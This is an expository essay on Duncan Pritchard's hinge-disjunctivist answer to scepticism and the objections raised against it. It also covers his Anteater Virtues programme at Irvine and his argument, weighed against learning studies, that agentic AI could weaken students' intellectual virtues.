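Pritchard's first answer to the sceptic, in *Epistemic Luck*, allowed someone to have knowledge without being able to tell what makes it knowledge. In *Open-access Book Symposium*, he admits that he was never fully persuaded by this answer, because he had in effect conceded that the sceptic was right about our reasons. He then worked on hinges and disjunctivism separately. He usually discussed only one in each talk, though occasionally someone who had heard him on the other asked how they fitted together.

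In the 2012 book, Pritchard tried to answer the sceptic with disjunctivism alone. Because that view was already controversial, he added only claims that other epistemologists could accept, which ruled out Wittgenstein's ideas. He followed G. E. Moore, who had argued that we know everyday truths and can therefore know that sceptical hypotheses are false. In Pritchard's version, I see that I have hands, so I know that I have them and can deduce that I am not a brain in a vat.

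The review *Epistemological Disjunctivism by Duncan Pritchard* found this strategy less convincing than the case for disjunctivism itself. It held that disjunctivism's real strength was to stop the sceptical problem from arising. Pritchard came to a similar view. He told Croce it was "hard to stomach" the idea that we have truth-guaranteeing reasons for rejecting sceptical hypotheses.

While writing that book, he realised that the two sceptical arguments had different sources and needed different answers. If we have hinge commitments, a disjunctivist need not claim to know that we are not brains in vats. Disjunctivism makes it easier to accept that some of our commitments aren't supported by reasons, since the reasons we do have can be as good as reasons get. He calls the combination "biscopic" because it uses both ideas together, like two eyes, while earlier answers used one at a time.

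The two halves of Pritchard's answer don't fit together perfectly. He grants that if my reasons favour an everyday belief over the vat hypothesis, I plausibly have some reason to think I am not in a vat. Yet he also says that hinge commitments have no rational standing. He could reply that the reason exists but my certainty doesn't rest on it, since I was just as certain before I saw the robin. That would be consistent, but hinge commitments would then be groundless only in the sense that nobody holds them for reasons.

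Pritchard expects some unease to remain even in readers who accept his answer. He uses "epistemic angst" for the justified anxiety of facing a paradox with no solution, and "epistemic vertigo" for the unease that remains once we have a solution. Vertigo is like the fear people feel at a height when they know they are safe. Once we notice that our most ordinary certainties rest on no reasons, we can't easily forget it. The comparison is a little too comforting, because someone on a high balcony usually has good reason to think the railing will hold, while Pritchard accepts that the über hinge commitment could be false.

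### Objections to disjunctivism

If my reason guarantees that there is a robin in the tree, and I can identify that reason by reflection, it seems that I could close my eyes and deduce by reflection alone that the robin is there. Pritchard calls this implausible result the access problem. One solution is to say that seeing that there is a robin is already a way of knowing it, so reflection tells me nothing new. But then my knowledge rests on a reason that already includes that knowledge, which looks circular. He calls this the basis problem.

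In *Epistemological disjunctivism and factive bases for belief*, Pritchard (2019) avoids the basis problem by denying that seeing that something is so always means knowing it. Suppose a friend jokes that the robin is a decoy, and you believe him. When he admits he was joking, you might say that you could see it was a robin all along. You did see that it was a robin, but you didn't know it while you believed him.

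As for the access problem, disjunctivism is a claim about paradigm cases of perceptual knowledge, in which you have already learned about the robin by looking. Reflection only identifies a reason that you got by seeing it. The decoy case is harder, because if you could still identify your reason by reflection, you could use it to prove your friend wrong without looking at the tree again. Pritchard can say that the friend's warning makes the reason inaccessible to you, but he then has to explain how, when you are still seeing the same bird.

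In *The Formulation of Epistemological Disjunctivism*, French suggests basing the view on seeing things rather than on seeing *that* something is the case. A toddler can see a robin without knowing what it is, so seeing a robin is different from knowing that one is there, but a robin still has to be there to be seen. This looks like a neater solution to the basis problem.

Smithies (2013), in *Epistemological Disjunctivism*, thinks the view is coherent but doubts that we need it. Other philosophers have argued that merely seeming to see hands can justify the belief that one has them, for example because real hands best explain the experience. Smithies argues that Pritchard must show that no such answer can work.

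Smithies also thinks Pritchard is too hard on victims of deception. If an evil genius gave you false experiences that you couldn't detect, your beliefs would still seem justified. In the 2012 book Pritchard called such beliefs blameless but not justified. Smithies replies that a deceived copy of a careful thinker is better placed than a deceived copy of someone brainwashed into irrationality, though neither is to blame. In his 2019 paper Pritchard allows that seeming to see something can be a genuine, though much weaker, reason. He could therefore give a better answer, that the careful thinker's copy has some justification, but less than the original.

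### Do we believe our hinges?

Mona Simion, Johanna Schnurr and Emma Gordon object that people plainly take themselves to believe that they have hands. Pritchard agrees, in the everyday sense of "believe", and denies it only in the narrow sense. This answers the objection as they put it, but leaves a great deal depending on a technical definition.

Annalisa Coliva, Pritchard's colleague at Irvine, challenges him on closure. In her review *Epistemic Angst*, Coliva (2016) asks how we could know that we have a hand and that this entails an external world, yet not know that there is one. She predicts that Pritchard will have to restrict closure to ordinary propositions, as other hinge epistemologists do. She developed the criticism in *Strange bedfellows* (Coliva 2018).

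Pritchard answers that Coliva's example doesn't fit his view, because having hands is a hinge commitment and "there is an external world" is, he thinks, nonsense. But he accepts that the problem arises for other cases. On his view I could truly say, "I know there is a robin in the tree, but I don't know that I'm not a brain in a vat." He thinks this sounds bad only because "I don't know" suggests doubt, and that it stops being puzzling once I explain that I am completely certain I'm not a brain in a vat. The explanation helps, but Pritchard and Coliva still refuse the same deductions. His claim to have saved closure amounts to saying that the principle doesn't cover those deductions, whereas Coliva says that it fails.

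Coliva instead regards hinges as assumptions that are part of what it is to be rational, and so reasonable to hold without evidence. If we may assume that our senses are broadly reliable, an experience of a robin gives us good reason to believe that a robin is there. A hinge epistemologist could then answer the underdetermination argument without disjunctivism.

Pritchard concedes that this makes sense on Coliva's account, though he doubts that it could give us decisive reasons. He can't take this option himself, because his hinge commitments are a matter of "animal" certainty and can't make anything else reasonable. Coliva's theory is simpler because it uses one idea to deal with both arguments. But a sceptic will ask why being unable to reason without an assumption makes that assumption reasonable. Pritchard avoids this question by not calling hinge commitments reasonable.

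Kusch doubts that hinges lack support. We have spent our lives seeing and feeling our hands, and although we have forgotten most of that evidence, enough remains to justify us. Wittgenstein's certainties also include the fact that water boils at 100°C, which people surely found out by investigation. Ram Neta argues that our total evidence supports even the über hinge commitment. Pritchard's reply to him, which is also relevant to Kusch, is that evidence can't turn our certainty into knowledge if it plays no part in why we are certain. This is plausible for hands, but much less so for the boiling point of water, which most of us learned at school.

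Kusch also questions whether the sceptic has to assess everything at once. The sceptic might leave our experiences and many of our beliefs unchallenged, and deny only that they show we are not in a vat. Pritchard can say that a brain in a vat would be radically mistaken, so doubting that we are outside the vat means doubting the über hinge commitment. But Wittgenstein thought that some doubts spread further than others. If water froze over a gas flame, he would be astonished and perhaps leave the matter to physicists, whereas doubting the identity of an old friend would throw everything into chaos. Pritchard needs a way to show that doubt about the vat would cause the same chaos, and Kusch finds none in the book.

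## What does Pritchard say about AI, and what is he doing about it at Irvine?

At Irvine, Pritchard has spent much of his time on the question of what universities are for. He thinks their main job is to develop students' intellectual character, and that AI has made this urgent. He told Silva (2025), in *Interview Duncan H. Pritchard*, that if people come to see education as just a supply of useful knowledge and skills, AI will soon replace the whole sector.

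His Center for Knowledge, Technology and Society brings philosophers together with researchers in fields such as law, nursing, education and cognitive science. UC Irvine lists professors of physics, mechanical engineering and English on the center's advisory board. Pritchard is also working on a broader, more humanistic education for future doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who often meet patients at the most important moments of the patients' lives.

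In 2024–25 Pritchard chaired the committee for Irvine's Year of Scholarly Values, a programme of campus events and podcasts on what scholars should care about and why universities exist. He told Byrd (*In Pursuit of Scholarly Values*) that many people worry about AI and cheating, but he saw a bigger threat to the public's understanding of what education is for.

### The Anteater Virtues

Pritchard's largest project at Irvine is Anteater Virtues, named after the university's mascot. It teaches curiosity, integrity, intellectual humility and intellectual tenacity. According to LearningWell's *Knowledge and Virtue at the University of California, Irvine*, he arrived in 2017 and the project began as a pilot that year, though UC Irvine dates it to 2018.

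All new students learn about the virtues in their orientation course. They can then take longer online modules within ordinary courses, often for extra credit, and finish with a capstone. Byrd reported that more than 3,000 students had continued beyond orientation since 2019. Hundreds of lecturers and teaching assistants have also taken modules. UC Irvine's *AV Training Syllabus* (2023) covers how to model the virtues in class and how researchers measure them. The Templeton Foundation paid to extend the project across the university, and a more recent $400,000 grant from the Lilly Endowment will go partly towards helping other universities adopt it. Irvine's degree programme for prisoners also uses the modules, which continues the interest in prison education that Pritchard developed in Scotland.

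Pritchard defined the four virtues for his department chair, Aaron James, in *Anteater Virtues*. Curiosity means pursuing feasible inquiries into important matters out of a desire for the truth. Integrity means being honest with others and oneself, and tenacity means continuing an inquiry despite obstacles. He thinks all intellectual virtues involve valuing the truth, which distinguishes them from critical thinking skills. A lawyer may reason brilliantly but care only about winning. We might be impressed by his skill, but we wouldn't admire his intellectual character.

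Pritchard told LearningWell that intellectual humility is respect for other people's viewpoints. He told James that it involves being aware that one can be wrong, and so being willing to learn from others. Neither definition requires a low opinion of oneself, which is what people often take humility to mean, so the best mathematician in a room could be humble while knowing that she is the best. The definitions don't quite match, since someone might worry constantly about her own mistakes and still have no patience with anyone else's ideas.

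Pritchard pairs humility with tenacity because many students think the two are opposites, as if having convictions meant not listening. He wants students to stand by their convictions but stay aware that they could be wrong.

### Do the modules work?

Pritchard and Gabe Avakian Orona, an education researcher, tested a module on curiosity in three Irvine courses in autumn 2019. The module contained about two and a half hours of recorded lectures, along with quizzes and exercises. *Inculcating curiosity* (Orona and Pritchard, 2022) reports that 264 of 602 students chose to take it for extra credit and 202 finished.

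Before and after the module, students rated themselves on two established scales, which measure how much people enjoy thinking and how much they want to learn new things. Their scores rose slightly, by about 0.18 and 0.13 standard deviations. The study had no control group, so the students might have become more curious anyway, and Orona and Pritchard say the results can't show that the module caused the gains.

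Orona, Pritchard and colleagues (2024) then ran a randomised trial of modules on all four virtues. They recruited 806 students but could analyse only 424, because many dropped out, were ineligible or had missing data. Within each course, they randomly assigned students to either the virtue modules or extra material on the course's subject. Over about seven weeks, self-reported curiosity rose by 0.20 standard deviations more in the virtue group than in the control group, and tenacity by 0.21. They found no significant effect on humility or integrity.

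These results are encouraging but tentative. Both gains only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four virtues at once. Students also rated themselves on statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and someone who has just taken a course on curiosity knows how a curious person would respond. That probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because it should have raised the humility and integrity scores too. A virtue is supposed to be a lasting trait, but the trial didn't follow up with students later or observe how they behaved.

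The modules had no effect on final course grades either, though students in both groups received extra credit, so this is a poor test. Byrd nevertheless writes in the university's magazine that researchers are finding academic gains. Richard Arum, the Irvine sociologist who directs the wider study of student outcomes, was more cautious, telling LearningWell that it is very hard to capture the attention of students or staff at a large public university.

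### How a phone could become part of someone's thinking

Pritchard's argument about AI draws on extended cognition, the subject of his large research project at Edinburgh. On this view, if someone used her phone to recall information as smoothly as other people use their memories, the phone could be part of her thinking rather than just a tool she consults.

This seems to conflict with theories that base knowledge on ability, since philosophers such as Sosa and Greco had located a person's abilities in that person's body. In his 2010 *Synthese* article "Cognitive Ability and the Extended Cognition Thesis", Pritchard argued that such theories can allow for extended knowledge. He also gave epistemic dependence an important role.

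In *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard (2018) explains what it takes for a process to belong to someone's thinking. For example, something you see may stir a memory that leads you to look somewhere else. If what you see conflicts with what you remember, you may look again or reconsider the memory. A device could become integrated in a similar way. Its user would not need separate evidence that it was reliable, just as most of us trust our eyesight without having checked it.

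Pritchard told Silva that he became interested in assistive technology because one of his sons attended a special needs school. He said his work with social scientists had shown that this kind of education promotes extended cognition, but he did not detail the evidence.

Pritchard doesn't think extending someone's knowledge is enough to educate them. In the 2018 paper, he imagines a child whose device gives her instant, reliable access to facts. She may know far more than earlier generations did, but she never questions what she receives or uses it to investigate anything. He thinks a school that produced such a child would have failed her.

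### The argument about agentic AI

In March 2026, Pritchard discussed AI with James, who mentioned his paper "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will". Agentic AI systems can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. As Pritchard summarised it for James, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology makes us smarter when we use our executive abilities to direct it and hand over only lower-level work.
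2. The intellectual virtues are executive abilities of this kind.
3. We develop and keep these virtues only by exercising them.
4. If AI takes over the directing, we lose that exercise and our virtues decline.

Pritchard gives the example of writing an essay. AI can produce the essay, but a student who writes her own has to read, reason and argue, which develops her intellectual virtues. Pritchard says those virtues will degrade over time if she regularly skips this work. In a podcast that UC Irvine published in April 2025, he described a vicious cycle in which taking shortcuts weakens a student's character and makes her more likely to take them again.

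The claim that we need executive abilities to direct technology is in tension with what he said in 2018, that people can integrate a device into their thinking without reflection or any intellectual virtue. He could reply that a tool can give us more knowledge in this way, but we need good judgement to become better thinkers. On that view, the child with the device would be better informed but not smarter in the sense he cares about.

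Calling the virtues executive abilities is reasonable, since a conscientious scientist decides when to check her data and uses her other skills to do it. But planning a project and dividing it into steps are executive abilities too, and a lawyer who cares only about winning may be excellent at both. Someone could hand over a lot of planning to AI without becoming less curious or honest. To predict a decline in virtue, Pritchard needs to show that AI takes over the kinds of work that exercise virtue.

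Pritchard's argument also depends on virtues fading without practice. He told Babri and Ozaki that "being virtuous is not like riding a bike", because learning it once isn't enough. That seems right, but people may differ in how much practice they need. A historian who has checked sources for thirty years might let AI draft a report and remain careful, but the risk is much greater for a first-year student. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a tool can remove the activity through which someone is still acquiring an ability.

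The prediction of decline also depends on how people use AI. One student might ask an agent for a finished essay, while another drafts her own argument, asks it for the strongest objections and checks whether they are any good. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) notes that two people could each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate a central argument. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) attributes the risk to "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over work without deciding what they should keep doing themselves. AI might even free people from tedious tasks so they can persevere with harder ones.

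Pritchard accepts much of this. He told James that people who retain their intellectual virtues will make much better use of AI, and told Silva that it could enhance students' education. So his title is too strong. It says that agentic AI will make us dumber, but his argument supports only the claim that it will if we let it do the directing.

He also grants that AI already does many things better than people. He told James it would now be unwise to learn coding, and he expects whole disciplines to disappear. He warned Silva that AI would make misinformation much worse. He expects widespread deception to make some kinds of knowledge much harder to get, though he doesn't think it changes what knowledge is. In all these statements, he is concerned with human thinking and education.

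### Can anyone hand over a virtue?

Pritchard told James that the intellectual virtues can't be "offloaded" to AI. This is consistent with his warning that AI could take over the work those virtues do, because people don't develop the virtues by having AI do that work for them.

In his 2018 paper, Pritchard gives a fuller argument, imagining a device that challenges its user whenever she seems to be jumping to a conclusion. She might eventually use it as smoothly as other people use their own habit of pausing to think, and he accepts that it could then be part of an extended ability. But she wouldn't have an intellectual virtue unless she also cared about the truth and consciously endorsed the habit. Pritchard argues that once she did, she would be using the device deliberately for her own purposes, so it would be an instrument again and no longer part of her thinking.

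That last step is doubtful. If someone reflects on her unaided habit of double-checking and decides that it helps her find the truth, the habit doesn't become an instrument. It is hard to see why the same reflection should turn the device into one. Pritchard's test for extended cognition compares the use of a device with its biological counterpart, so a device-assisted virtue should be compared with an ordinary virtue, which is just as reflective.

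Even if a device can be part of a virtue, its user still has to care about the truth herself, so Pritchard's claim that virtue "cannot be offloaded" is largely a matter of definition. An AI agent might plan an inquiry, check the sources and correct its own mistakes better than most people, without making its user any more virtuous. More capable agents therefore can't refute the claim, but they can make it easier to avoid the work that develops virtue.

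For the same reason, the definition doesn't show that people will keep a job that machines can't do. An employer who needs sources checked may not care whether the checker loves the truth. Yet when James suggested there was a way to stay ahead of the machines, Pritchard agreed, "on this score at least". He also told Silva that AI won't replace philosophy because it lacks the capacity for genuine philosophical reflection, but he gave no argument that it lacks this capacity.

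In the 2018 paper, Pritchard offers a better reason to value virtue, no matter how capable AI becomes. He suggests that the intellectual virtues are part of what makes a life go well, and so are valuable for their own sake. He argues that a virtuous person might give up a skill that had stopped being useful but would never willingly lose a virtue.

### What studies of learning with AI have measured

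Trials of AI in education have found both gains and losses. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practising maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Greg Kestin and colleagues, 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class.

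Both results fit the idea that it matters which work students still do themselves. But the trials measured learning in maths and physics, and a student can do badly in an exam without having become less curious or honest.

A study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, matches Pritchard's essay example more closely. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, the abstract of an April 2026 conference talk that uses Pritchard's framework, cites the study when it warns that students' own abilities may degrade. But less brain activity is to be expected when people do less of a task, so the finding isn't good evidence of lasting decline.

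*Process-Constituted Intelligence* discusses the most relevant evidence, which comes from randomised trials with 1,222 participants. People did better in mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had AI help. After losing it, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. Giving up sooner is at least related to a lack of tenacity, but a virtue in Pritchard's sense is a settled trait that includes a love of truth, and none of the trials measured such a trait. People may also give up after losing a tool because the task seems more tedious.

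Evidence for a general decline is weaker still. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of research on deskilling, describes the effect of digital technology on thinking as highly contested. It reports a study that linked dependence on AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but weaker thinkers may also rely on AI more. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* cites a 2026 article by Cash and colleagues, who think that repeatedly handing over an activity may weaken that specific skill but warn against inferring a broad decline in cognitive ability. Pritchard goes well beyond this evidence when he predicts that AI will "make us all stupider" unless we keep cultivating our virtues.

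Pritchard and his colleagues are studying whether students who take Anteater Virtues are more likely to use AI with integrity. He told Silva in 2025 that the early signs were promising. Another conference abstract from April 2026, *Measuring Students' Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, reports on an online course about intellectual virtues, though it doesn't say whether this was Anteater Virtues. The researchers looked for signs such as text pasted from a chatbot, and concluded that 28 of 77 students had AI answer at least one question for them. Some of the abstract's figures are inconsistent. The true number may well be higher, because the researchers had read only 15 per cent of the answers closely.

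By comparison, Kapoor reported a study in which at least 9 per cent of students who used AI admitted to cheating with it. The gap may exist partly because some students cheat without admitting it. The researchers on the virtues course found their result especially concerning because of the course's subject. But the students had volunteered for a study and may not have cared much about the quizzes, and without a comparison group the researchers could not tell whether learning about integrity made them any less likely to cheat.
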